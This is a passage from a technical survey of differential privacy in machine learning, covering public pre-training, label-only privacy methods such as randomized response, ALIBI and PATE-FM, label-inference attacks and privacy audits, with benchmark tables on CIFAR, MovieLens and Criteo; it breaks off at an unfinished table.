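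The X-ray results of Berrada and colleagues are the best answer to the second objection. Tramèr and colleagues accept them as evidence that public features can transfer to specialised tasks, but point out that the study has no privately trained baseline that starts from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Later scores of 78% to 80% without public data suggest that public data adds eight to ten points, though the two groups used different networks and training methods.

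Addressing the first objection requires a different public starting point, however accurate the model is. This could be carefully curated data, data from people who gave informed consent, or a public model that was itself pre-trained with differential privacy, like VaultGemma. At a minimum, anyone who reports an ε should state which data it does not cover.

The third problem Tramèr and colleagues raise is that the largest models don't fit on a phone or laptop, so a service may protect its training data with DP while requiring every user to upload their own data to a server. They acknowledge that small models have improved since they first made this point.

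### Zero-shot scores as the reference at ε = 0

Models like CLIP can classify images without training examples for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The classifier turns each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the class whose text best matches the image. This uses no private data, so it has ε = 0 and δ = 0 for the private dataset.

The table compares such scores with those from private training. Both scores come from the same CLIP model for the medical tasks, but from different models for the other two.

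| Task | Zero-shot | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 96.2% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 85.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 59.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Retinas (AUC) | 50.7% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

On CIFAR-10, zero-shot CLIP beats De and colleagues' fine-tuned network at ε = 1, so anyone free to use CLIP would do better not to train on the private images. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore want zero-shot scores listed beside private results that allow any public data. On the medical tasks, private training adds 15 to 23 points, so those benchmarks still measure private learning. A model with a poor zero-shot score may also have good features. For example, the CLIP model scored close to chance on the retinal images until it was trained on private examples.

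### Choosing what to train

Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, analysed the choice between the last layer and all layers in a simple two-layer linear network. When DP-SGD trains only the last layer, their bound on the loss settles at

γ + kσ²,

where γ is the lowest loss possible with the frozen features, k is the number of weights in the last layer and σ here is the noise per weight. Full fine-tuning can improve the features and so escape γ, but it suffers more from noise. The last layer alone should therefore do best when the features are good or the noise is heavy. In between, it should help to train the last layer first and then everything.

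They found this order in experiments. With a 50-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, the accuracies were:

| Noise multiplier σ | Last layer only | Last layer for 5 epochs, then all | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

The order is believable, but the values of σ at which it changes can't be applied to other runs. Ke and colleagues used batches of only 64 images, so at σ = 1 the noise on the averaged gradient was 27 times that in De and colleagues' from-scratch run at ε = 8. The two middle rows also have too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. With a well-tuned method, full fine-tuning was already ahead on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

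The number of private examples also matters. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) found that full fine-tuning did worst under DP when examples were few. Training the last layer alone did well only if the private images resembled the public ones. FiLM was a good compromise. It adjusts the scale and offset of existing features, and trains fewer than 0.05% of the weights below the last layer.

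For language models, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that full fine-tuning gave the best overall balance of usefulness and protection. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, also stayed useful. Prefix-tuning, which trains only extra vectors placed before the input, lost so much quality under DP that the paper advises against it.

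*Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) argues for searching over which layers to train. On sensitive data that search uses privacy budget, so a rule of thumb is a sensible starting point. Training only the last layer is safer with a few hundred examples, or with ε around 1 and many classes, and it takes the least computation. With tens of thousands of examples and a larger ε, full fine-tuning is usually worth the extra computation, especially if the private images look unlike the public ones. On the retinas at ε = 8, full fine-tuning beat fine-tuning only the last layer by almost 12 points.

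Training without public data is the right choice when nobody can vouch for the public data, or when the aim is to compare private training methods. The loss in performance can also be surprisingly small. On the chest X-rays at ε = 3, Mokhtari and colleagues' best-tuned wavelet model scored 82.2%, while a similarly tuned linear classifier on the larger CLIP model's features scored 82.0%.

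## Protecting only the labels

Public data reduces the accuracy lost to private training because it leaves less to learn from the private examples. Protecting less of each example also reduces the loss in accuracy. If every potential attacker already has the features, hiding them achieves nothing, and the whole privacy budget can go to the labels.

Online advertising is the standard case. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) describes an advertising network that already has the user's profile and the details of the ad, while only the advertiser knows whether the user later bought something. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) adds the examples of film ratings, where the streaming service knows which films it offered, and surveys that ask for age, gender and income, where only the income is sensitive.

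*Label differential privacy via clustering* (Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2021) gives a less clear example. A hospital wants outside experts to build a model that diagnoses a rare illness from age, sex and race, so it shares those features and hides only who has the illness. But detailed demographic features can identify a patient, and label-only protection doesn't hide that the patient is in the hospital's records.

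Protecting only the labels is the wrong choice when the features are sensitive. Rao and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, which contain biometric information about the patient, while the diagnosis may already be in a public registry. A model with label-only protection could reproduce every X-ray it was trained on without violating the privacy guarantee.

(ε, δ)-label DP requires the same inequality as full DP, but only for pairs of datasets that differ in a single example's label. This is a guarantee under substitution, since one label replaces another.

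### Randomized response

The simplest way to get label DP is older than differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. With K possible labels, it reports the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). The chance that the true label survives is:

| ε | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
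|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

At ε = 1, more than three-quarters of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but a network can still learn from them. Of the 5,000 pictures of frogs, about 1,160 keep the label "frog", and about 427 get each of the nine wrong labels. "Frog" is still their most common label, so a network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will classify frogs correctly.

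The labels are private because any noisy label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another. Training uses only the noisy labels, so it counts as post-processing, and the same guarantee holds for the trained model with δ = 0.

Each label receives noise once, and training reuses the same noisy label in every epoch. If training instead drew a new noisy label each epoch at ε = 1, simple composition would give a total ε of 100 after 100 epochs, and anyone who saw the draws could guess the true label by picking the most frequent one. DP-SGD, in contrast, goes back to the private data at every step and uses some of the privacy budget each time.

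This makes label DP much easier to run than DP-SGD. It needs no clipping, per-example gradients or privacy accountant, and it allows batch normalization. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that data scientists can also experiment freely with the noisy dataset, so tuning causes no further privacy loss as long as they don't check the results against the true private labels. People can randomize their own labels before sending them, so nobody has to trust a central organization with the originals.

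### Narrowing the choice of labels

Randomized response wastes probability on labels that are obviously wrong. If a picture shows either a cat or a dog, reporting "truck" helps nobody. Ghazi and colleagues' method, RRWithPrior, uses a prior for each example, which is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_K for its possible labels. The prior must not depend on that example's true label. The method has three steps:

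1. For each k from 1 to K, take the k most likely labels and compute w_k = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) times their total prior probability.
2. Choose the k with the largest w_k.
3. If the true label is among those k labels, apply randomized response to them alone. Otherwise, report one of the k at random.

Suppose ε = 1 and the prior gives 50% to cat, 30% to dog and 2.5% to each of the other eight classes. Then w₁ is 0.50, w₂ is 0.58 and w₃ is 0.48, so the method reports either cat or dog. If the prior is accurate, the reported label is correct 58% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary randomized response. The guarantee stays at ε because the choice of k depends only on the prior. Ghazi and colleagues proved that no other method with the same ε is correct more often.

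Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* that labels that are correct more often are not necessarily more useful for training. If the prior gives one label a probability of 90%, then at ε = 1 the method always reports that label, which is right 90% of the time but adds no information to the prior.

If no prior is available, multi-stage training creates one. The two-stage version first splits the examples into two groups without looking at their labels. It applies ordinary randomized response to the first group's labels and trains a network on the result. That network then predicts label probabilities for each image in the second group, and RRWithPrior uses these as its priors. Finally, a new network trains on the noisy labels from both groups. Because each true label is used only once, the total privacy loss stays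 at ε instead of doubling.

These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and no outside images:

| ε | One stage (randomized response) | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.96% | 63.67% |
| 2 | 82.38% | 86.05% |
| 3 | 89.89% | 92.19% |
| 4 | 92.58% | 93.37% |
| 8 | 94.70% | 94.52% |
| No privacy | 94.96% | – |

A third stage added another one or two points in the cases Ghazi and colleagues tried. At ε = 8 nearly all the labels are already correct, so the second stage has little to improve.

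When these results appeared, the best DP-SGD score without outside images was 69.3% at ε = 3, more than 20 points lower. Full DP has since reached 85.3% at ε = 8 and about 73% at ε = 1, using networks first trained on random patterns. That 73% is higher than both label-only scores at ε = 1, but DP-SGD results normally define ε by adding or removing an example, while label-only results define it by substitution. Full DP at ε = 1 corresponds to about ε = 2 under substitution, where two-stage training reaches 86%, so protecting only the labels still gives about 13 points higher accuracy.

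A prior can also come from the images, because label DP treats them as public. Ghazi and colleagues grouped the images using a network trained without labels, then counted the labels in each group and added noise to the counts. Suppose a group contains 500 images, of which 400 show cats. Changing one label changes two counts by 1 each. Even at ε = 0.05, the noise on each count therefore has a standard deviation of about 57, so "cat" will almost certainly still have the highest count.

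This works at privacy budgets where randomized response fails. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that at ε = 0.1, ordinary randomized response reached 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Priors from the same domain raised this to 66.3%, and priors from outside it to 87.6%. At ε = 8, however, Ghazi and colleagues found that using such priors gave lower accuracy than using none, because the groups are not perfectly accurate and randomized response changes few labels at that budget.

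Esfandiari and colleagues also group examples by their features. Their method replaces some labels with random draws from the group's noisy label distribution, so a cat's replacement label is usually still "cat". It works best when the groups are large and the labels within each group are similar.

### Adding noise to a list instead of the label

Multi-stage training has to set each noisy label permanently before the network is fully trained. ALIBI, by Malek and colleagues, avoids this by keeping more information. It writes the label as K numbers, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and adds Laplace noise to each. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and wider tails than Gaussian noise. Its scale is λ = 2/ε, because changing the label changes two entries by 1 each.

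The noisy list o never changes, but the label that the network trains on does. At each step, ALIBI treats the network's current prediction p as a prior and applies Bayes' rule:

probability of class c ∝ p_c · exp( −(1/λ) Σ_k |o_k − [k = c]| ),

where [k = c] is 1 if k equals c and 0 otherwise. The network then trains on these probabilities. As its predictions improve, so do the labels, and none of this uses any more of the privacy budget.

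The noisy list can change the odds between two classes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 20 at ε = 3. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 95% and "truck" 0.5%, the strongest possible evidence for "truck" still leaves "frog" about nine times as likely. A wrong noisy label may therefore fail to overturn a confident prediction, but so may a correct label when the prediction is wrong.

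The advantage is largest when there are many classes. These are results on CIFAR-100, all with a ResNet-18:

| ε | One stage | Two stages | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.96% | 28.74% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 46.28% | 50.15% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 68.34% | 70.58% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 73.59% | 74.14% | 74.4% |

Without privacy, Ghazi and colleagues reached 76.4% accuracy and Malek and colleagues about 79%, so better training may explain part of the difference. But it can hardly explain a gain of 26 points at ε = 3, because the methods are nearly equal at ε = 8.

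Zhao and colleagues also replace the label with a list, but theirs contains only zeros and ones. Each entry is correct with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 82% at ε = 3 regardless of the number of classes. A list for CIFAR-100 would therefore have a 1 for about 18 wrong classes, but these classes vary from image to image, so a network trained on many lists can learn which entry is most often 1 for each kind of picture. In their experiments, the method matched earlier ones when there were few classes and did clearly better when there were many.

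### Letting teachers vote

In Malek and colleagues' other method, PATE-FM, the final network uses only a few hundred noisy labels, rather than one for every image, because it can learn most of what it needs from the unlabelled images.

In one CIFAR-10 run, 200 "teacher" networks each received 250 of the labels and all 50,000 images. They trained with FixMatch, a method for learning from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. When the network makes a confident prediction about a slightly altered image, FixMatch uses it as the label for a heavily altered copy of the same image.

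The teachers then voted on randomly chosen images. The program added noise to the leading class's vote count, and if the result was high enough, it added noise to the counts again and released the winner. A "student" network then trained on 500 of these answers and all the unlabelled images. Changing one private label affects only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per image, which rarely changes the winner when most teachers agree.

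The table compares the two methods at similar accuracies. PATE-FM's values of ε are for δ = 10⁻⁵, while ALIBI has δ = 0.

| Dataset | PATE-FM: accuracy | PATE-FM: ε | ALIBI: accuracy | ALIBI: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 0.18 | 71.0% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 0.29 | 84.2% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 1.6 | 94.0% | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 16 | 51.6% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 715 | 71.4% | 6.3 |

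On CIFAR-10, PATE-FM is far better. On CIFAR-100, each teacher needs examples of 100 classes, so the best run used only 20 teachers. A single vote matters much more among 20 teachers than among 200, and the student needed 9,400 answers instead of 500.

PATE-FM also took 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI, and it depends on image alterations that have no obvious equivalent for other kinds of data. ALIBI is therefore the more practical default unless there are few classes, ε must be small, and computing power is plentiful.

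### Newer methods

Randomized response produces ordinary label noise, so any method for learning from noisy labels can be used after it. *XMix* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) calculates that ε = 1 with ten classes is equivalent to replacing 85.3% of the labels with random ones. Its method finds similar images that share a noisy label, treats those labels as probably correct, and predicts the remaining labels.

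With 90% of CIFAR-10's labels replaced, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.75 by the paper's formula, XMix reached 95.9% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, replacing 90% of the labels corresponds to ε ≈ 2.5, and XMix reached 68.0%. Both scores are far above those of multi-stage training at slightly larger privacy budgets.

XMix measures similarity with DINOv2, a network trained on outside images, so these scores count as results that use public data. Outside images aren't essential, though. A simpler version of the method reached 87.2% with features learned from CIFAR-10's own images, compared with 91.2% with DINOv2 at the same noise level.

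Rare classes are another problem. Liu and Ding (2026), in *BlockRR*, tested RRWithPrior on a version of CIFAR-10 in which four classes had only 1,000 to 1,500 training images each. At small ε it often dropped those classes from the list of possible labels, so the network never learned them. BlockRR divides the classes into common and rare ones and uses different probabilities for each group, but keeps the rare labels possible. These are the results at ε = 2:

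| Method | Overall accuracy | Average accuracy per class |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| RRWithPrior | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| BlockRR | 78.9% | 74.0% |

BlockRR fixes a problem in RRWithPrior that ordinary randomized response doesn't have. BlockRR's gain of 0.1 points in overall accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs, and its average accuracy per class is two points lower. The test is also unfair to RRWithPrior, because Liu and Ding used one prior for the whole dataset. Ghazi and colleagues' version gives each image its own prior, so the correct label can still rank first for a picture of a rare animal.

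Randomized response can also protect numerical labels, such as incomes, in regression, where the model predicts a number. The method in *RPWithPrior* (Liu and Ding, 2026) chooses a range of plausible values and draws a random number from it, with values close to the true one e^ε times as likely as the others.

### Ratings and ad clicks

CIFAR-10 is a strange test for label DP, since anyone who has the picture can see the label. Film ratings are more realistic. Ghazi and colleagues used a million ratings from the website MovieLens and measured the typical error in stars. At ε = 3, the error was 0.902 with one stage of training and 0.891 with two, compared with 0.868 without privacy. An earlier method with full DP had an error of 0.915 at an ε of at least 10.

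Ad clicks are a harder case. Wu and colleagues trained on 800,000 records from the advertising company Criteo, in which about 3% of people clicked. They scored the models by log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Lower is better, and always predicting a 3% chance of a click gives a log loss of 0.135.

| Method | No privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
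| Randomized response | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.204 | 0.360 |
| Randomized response with noise correction | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| Teacher voting | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.194 | 0.248 |

At ε = 2 and below, every method did worse than the constant prediction. Randomized response does badly because most of the clicks in its noisy labels are false. At ε = 1, it flips 27% of the labels, so about 17,500 of the roughly 24,000 real clicks remain, while about 209,000 non-clicks become false clicks. RRWithPrior does no better with a prior of 97% for "no click", because at ε ≤ 2 it outputs "no click" for every example.

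More data would help, and Wu and colleagues used only a tiny part of a collection with over 4 billion records. Still, label DP for advertising will probably give results closer to these than to those on CIFAR-10.

### Guessing the labels from the features

The main objection to label DP is that an attacker can often recover the labels anyway. The attacker already has the training features, so they can run the finished model on them and use its predictions as guesses for the labels. In Wu and colleagues' test at ε = 0.1, this attack recovered 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels when the model used priors from outside images.

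A smaller ε would not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues proved that no value of ε or δ above zero can guarantee that an attacker gets any labels wrong. Suppose there are two kinds of example, with 10,000 of each, and all examples of the same kind have the same label. At ε = 0.1, randomized response leaves only 52.5% of the labels unchanged on average, so each kind would have about 5,250 correct labels and 4,750 wrong ones. Chance almost never reverses a majority that large, so a model that learns the majority label for each kind reveals all 20,000 original labels.

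Their reply to the objection is that this counts the wrong thing. Someone with a good classifier for animal photographs could label CIFAR-10 without ever seeing the private model. What matters is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the best possible guess from the features alone. If the labels are independent of each other given the features, label DP limits this advantage to

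1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

With δ = 0, the bound is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 90 at ε = 3. It is useful at small ε but weak at the values where the CIFAR-10 results look best.

On the Criteo data, the attack correctly inferred about 97% of the labels at ε = 2, mostly by guessing that nobody clicked. When Wu and colleagues gave clicks and non-clicks equal total weight, the attack did slightly worse than their estimate of how well anyone could guess the labels from the features.

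This is a good answer to the claim that label DP doesn't work, but the comparison assumes an attacker who can already make the best possible guess, which a real attacker may not be able to do. If a hospital publishes a model that predicts an illness from age and postcode, an insurer could learn for the first time who is likely to have it. DP doesn't hide general patterns like this one, so anyone worried about such harm has reason to reconsider publishing the model.

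Malek and colleagues therefore distinguish between inference tasks, where the features determine the label, and prediction tasks, where the outcome is still uncertain. They see label DP as mainly useful for prediction tasks. Someone's profile may be evidence that they will buy a product, but it doesn't determine whether they will, so the label still contains information to protect.

Full DP can be the better choice even when only the label is sensitive, if the attacker doesn't have the features. Without the image, an attacker can guess a CIFAR-10 label correctly only 10% of the time. A model trained with label DP may leak the image, which would make the label easy to guess. Wu and colleagues proved that full DP limits the attacker's advantage over that 10%, while label DP does not.

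### Measuring what a model reveals

An audit attacks a trained model and converts the attacker's success into a lower limit on ε. The formal guarantee gives an upper limit, so the true value lies between the two. For label DP, the audit must not credit the attacker for guessing labels that are obvious from the features.

Malek and colleagues did this by giving 1,000 training images wrong labels. For each image, the attacker had to choose between the wrong label used in training and another wrong label, so the picture was no help. On CIFAR-100, at about 70% accuracy, the estimated ε from the attack was between 2.8 and 3.5 for ALIBI, compared with a guarantee of 6.3. For PATE-FM, it was only 0.4 to 1.0, although the guarantee was 715.

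PATE-FM may therefore be much more private than its proof shows. But a stronger attack could reveal more, and only the proven guarantee limits how much any attack can reveal. An ε of 715 would be a poor basis for promising customers privacy, even if the model did well in one test.

Putting wrong labels into a company's training data is also inconvenient and can make the model worse. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that leaves the training data unchanged. After training, the attacker sees each example with either its real label or one drawn from a second model's predictions, and has to say whether the label is real. The second model can be an earlier version of the same system, so a company may not need to train anything extra.

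The test assumes that the second model's labels are realistic. If the attacker can spot them without using the private model, the audit overestimates the privacy loss. These are the lower limits on ε that it found on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Guarantee of ε = 1 | Guarantee of ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 0.43 | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| RRWithPrior with an outside prior | 0.90 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
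| PATE-FM | 0.79 | 2.22 | 2.42 |
| ALIBI | 0.67 | 2.18 | 2.53 |

The audit clearly detects the protection at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 the results are almost the same as without privacy. A low score does not prove that a model is safe, because the models in the last column have no finite ε and the attack still found no more than about 2.5.

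## Why hiding features costs more than hiding labels

On CIFAR-10, hiding only the labels gives accuracy about 13 points higher than full DP at a comparable privacy guarantee. The gradient of a single example partly explains this gap.

Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the network at image x, which is the K × p table of derivatives of the K class scores with respect to the p weights. Let π(x) be the list of predicted probabilities, and let e_y be a list with 1 for the true class y and 0 for the others. For the loss that classifiers normally use, the gradient is

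∇l = J(x)ᵀ (π(x) − e_y).

The label appears only in e_y. Changing the label from "frog" to "truck" changes the gradient by J(x)ᵀ(e_frog − e_truck), up to sign, which anyone who knows the image and the current weights can calculate. For a given image, the gradient has only K possible values, and the differences between them span at most K − 1 directions. In De and colleagues' 40-layer network, that is at most 9 directions out of 8.9 million.

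Changing the image changes both J(x) and π(x), so the new gradient can point in any direction in the p-dimensional space, and the noise has to cover every direction to hide the change.

For example, a network with a single linear layer computes class scores Wx, where W is a table of weights with one row per class. Its gradient is the table (π − e_y)xᵀ. Suppose the image has two pixels, x = (2, 1), and the network gives three classes the probabilities π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

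| Row of the gradient | If the label is class 1 | If the label is class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Class 2 | (0.6, 0.3) | (−1.4, −0.7) |
| Class 3 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

Every row of the gradient is a multiple of the image, (2, 1), and the label only affects the multipliers. If the image were (1, −3), every row would be a multiple of (1, −3).

The direction of the change matters much more than its length. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) splits this gradient into xπᵀ, which doesn't depend on the label, and −xe_yᵀ, which does. If x has length at most 1, the label-dependent part, which is the part that needs noise, also has length at most 1, whereas the whole gradient can have length √2. This difference halves the main error term from noise, which is useful but far too small an effect to explain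 the results on CIFAR-10.

### Adding noise once or at every step

Randomized response adds noise to each label only once. Doing the same to an image would destroy it. If each of the image's 3,072 values lies between 0 and 1, two images can be up to 55 apart in Euclidean distance. For an ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 270 on every value.

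Rao and colleagues cite methods that need less noise because they first average the pixels in each cell of a grid. Those methods are designed for publishing pictures in which nobody can recognise a person, and their tests measure whether people can be recognised, not how accurate a classifier is.

DP-SGD therefore protects the gradients instead of the images, but it has to do so every time an image enters a batch. In De and colleagues' run at ε = 8, each image entered a batch about 650 times, and the noise had to be large enough to cover all those uses.

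### Comparing the bounds for convex losses

Ghazi and colleagues proved that, with a convex loss, the error from label DP need not depend on the number of weights at all. Their algorithm visits each example once and applies randomized response to its label. Let g(k) be the gradient the example would have with label k, and let ỹ be the noisy label. The update uses

ĝ = (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1) · [ g(ỹ) − Σ_k g(k)/(e^ε + K − 1) ].

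Subtracting the sum cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average, and the factor in front restores the original length, so the average of ĝ equals the true gradient. But a single ĝ can be longer than the true gradient by a factor of order K/ε when ε is small.

In the bound RV/√T, used earlier for noisy gradient descent, T is now N and V is of order CK/ε, where C is again the greatest length of a true gradient and R the width of the region that contains the weights. Apart from a factor of log N, the excess loss is therefore of order

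CR · K/(ε√N).

For full DP, the corresponding bound, without its factor for δ, is CR · (1/√N + √p/(εN)). With N = 50,000, K = 10 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the two compare as follows:

| Weights | Label DP | Full DP |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 2.7 million | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| 8.9 million | 0.045 | 0.064 |

The label bound is better only for networks with more than about K²N = 5 million weights, or 4 million if we keep the 1/√N term. De and colleagues' 16-layer network has 2.7 million weights, so by these bounds it should do better with full DP. In practice, it reached 56.8% with full DP at ε = 1, while two-stage training reached 63.7% with only the labels hidden. The bounds can explain only part of the gap.

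The threshold depends on N because the two methods add noise differently. Randomized response adds noise to each label separately, so the noise in the sum over all examples grows with √N. DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum of a batch, and the amount doesn't depend on the batch size. More data therefore helps full DP faster than it helps randomized response, and with enough data the number of weights no longer matters much.

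The theorem also covers only ε below 1, and randomized response improves quickly above that. For ten classes, the factor in front of ĝ falls from 6.8 at ε = 1 to 2.6 at ε = 2, 1.5 at ε = 3 and 1.2 at ε = 4. At ε = 4 the labels have little noise, but DP-SGD still adds about a quarter as much noise as at ε = 1. This fits the experiments, where label-only training had its largest lead at moderate budgets.

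Label DP can do better still if δ can be above 0. Ghazi and colleagues analysed a version that keeps the true label and adds Gaussian noise to the gradient, but only within the span of the K gradients g(1), …, g(K). The algorithm can calculate this span without using the label because the features are public. The noise's length is then proportional to √K instead of √p, and the bound improves to order √K/(ε√N), again without the factor for δ. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, this bound is 0.014, which lowers the threshold to about KN = 500,000 weights.

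### A problem that full DP makes impossible

The convex bounds compare amounts of error, but a learner can also solve some problems with label DP that it can't solve with full DP. The simplest is learning a threshold t from examples, where a number is labeled 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise.

The VC dimension of a family of classifiers measures its flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Without privacy, a finite VC dimension makes a family learnable from a limited number of examples. Ghazi and colleagues cite a proof by Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer that the same holds under label DP.

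For thresholds, it is easy to see why. If 50,000 numbers are public, a threshold can label them in at most 50,001 ways. The learner takes one threshold for each way, counts its mistakes, and then picks one of these thresholds at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε·mistakes/2). Changing one label changes each count by at most 1, so this choice satisfies ε-label DP. At ε = 1, the chosen threshold has a 95% chance of making at most 28 more mistakes on the 50,000 examples than the best one.

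With full DP, the numbers are private too, so the learner can't use them to make a short list of candidates. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that a family is learnable under full DP only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make in a prediction game. In each round, the opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the correct label. The labels announced so far must always fit some classifier in the family.

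For thresholds on the real line, the opponent can keep picking the midpoint of the interval in which t might lie and declaring the learner's prediction wrong. Each answer halves the interval, and this can go on forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, even though the VC dimension is 1, so no learner with full DP can learn these thresholds.

This result has little to do with the accuracy lost on photographs. The proven minimum number of examples grows with the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of the Littlestone dimension to bring it down to 1 or less. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and for 64-bit numbers the dimension is only 64, which takes four logarithms.

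### Removing noise with the known features

The formula for the gradient also suggests a way to improve DP-SGD when only the labels need protection. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first clips the gradients and adds noise as usual. It then uses the images to find the region where the true gradient could lie, and projects the noisy gradient onto it.

The simplest version calculates the gradient each image in the batch would have under each of the K labels. The true gradient is a combination of these, so projecting the noisy gradient onto their span removes noise without changing the signal. For a batch of 16,384 images and ten classes, the span has at most 163,840 dimensions. In a network with 8.9 million weights, the projection would make the noise vector about seven times shorter.

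However, the span depends on which images are in the batch, so the projected gradient can reveal which ones were used. That rules out amplification by subsampling, so this version of DP-SGD needs much more noise. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, it scored 64.5%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary DP-SGD.

LabelDP-Pro avoids the problem by projecting onto gradients from a second, independent batch. It also restricts the result to weighted averages of those gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The true gradient may lie slightly outside this region, so the projection introduces some bias, which shrinks as the batches grow. In the same test, this version scored 91.1%.

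These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights:

| ε | Best method that randomizes labels | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1.0 | 60.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

The projection raised DP-SGD's accuracy by only one to three points, and the baseline was weak, since De and colleagues got 56.8% at ε = 1. We would expect a small gain if noise in most directions does little damage. The projection is also slow because it takes about 200 iterations per training step.

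A second experiment suggests that label DP's more important advantage is that the images count as public, so a network can train on them without using any privacy budget. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10's images without their labels, then trained only a classifier on the resulting features. At ε = 0.5, DP-SGD reached 87.1% accuracy and LabelDP-Pro reached 87.4%.

Learning features from the images without noise therefore raised DP-SGD's accuracy by about 50 points, and the projection added 0.3 points. The network also differed, but that can hardly explain such a large change. With full DP, the images are private, so the network has to learn its features from noisy gradients or from outside data. This is probably the largest reason protecting the images lowers accuracy so much on CIFAR-10.

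On advertising data, the projection itself helped much more. The task was to predict whether someone who saw an ad would go on to buy the product, and the guarantee covered all the labels from one user together. The scores are AUC, with up to two records per user:

| ε | Randomized response | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56.2% | 68.6% | 78.0% |
| 1.0 | 71.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
| 5.0 | 80.4% | 74.1% | 79.3% |
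| No privacy | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |

Randomized response is the most accurate method at ε = 5, but both gradient methods are more accurate than it at ε = 1 and below. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) found the same pattern and called it counter-intuitive, because DP-SGD was more accurate at small ε despite giving the stronger guarantee. The pattern is less surprising given how the noise adds up in each method. Ad datasets are large, so K²N can easily exceed the number of weights even with only two classes. DP-SGD is therefore worth trying even when only the labels are sensitive.

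### When only some features are sensitive

In many datasets, the label and only some of the features are sensitive. An advertising network may know which website showed an ad and which browser the visitor used, but not whether the visitor had put the product in a shopping cart on another site. For this case, *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one example's label, its sensitive features or both, while its known features stay the same.

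Their method, called Hybrid, splits the privacy budget between two phases:

1. It applies randomized response to the labels and trains a reduced model that uses only the known features. This phase gets 60% of ε, up to a maximum of 3.
2. It trains the full model on all the features with DP-SGD, using the rest of the budget.

They tested it on about 16 million ad displays from Criteo. The table shows how much each method increased 1 − AUC compared with training without privacy, so lower is better.

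| ε | Randomized response, known features only | DP-SGD on all features | Hybrid |
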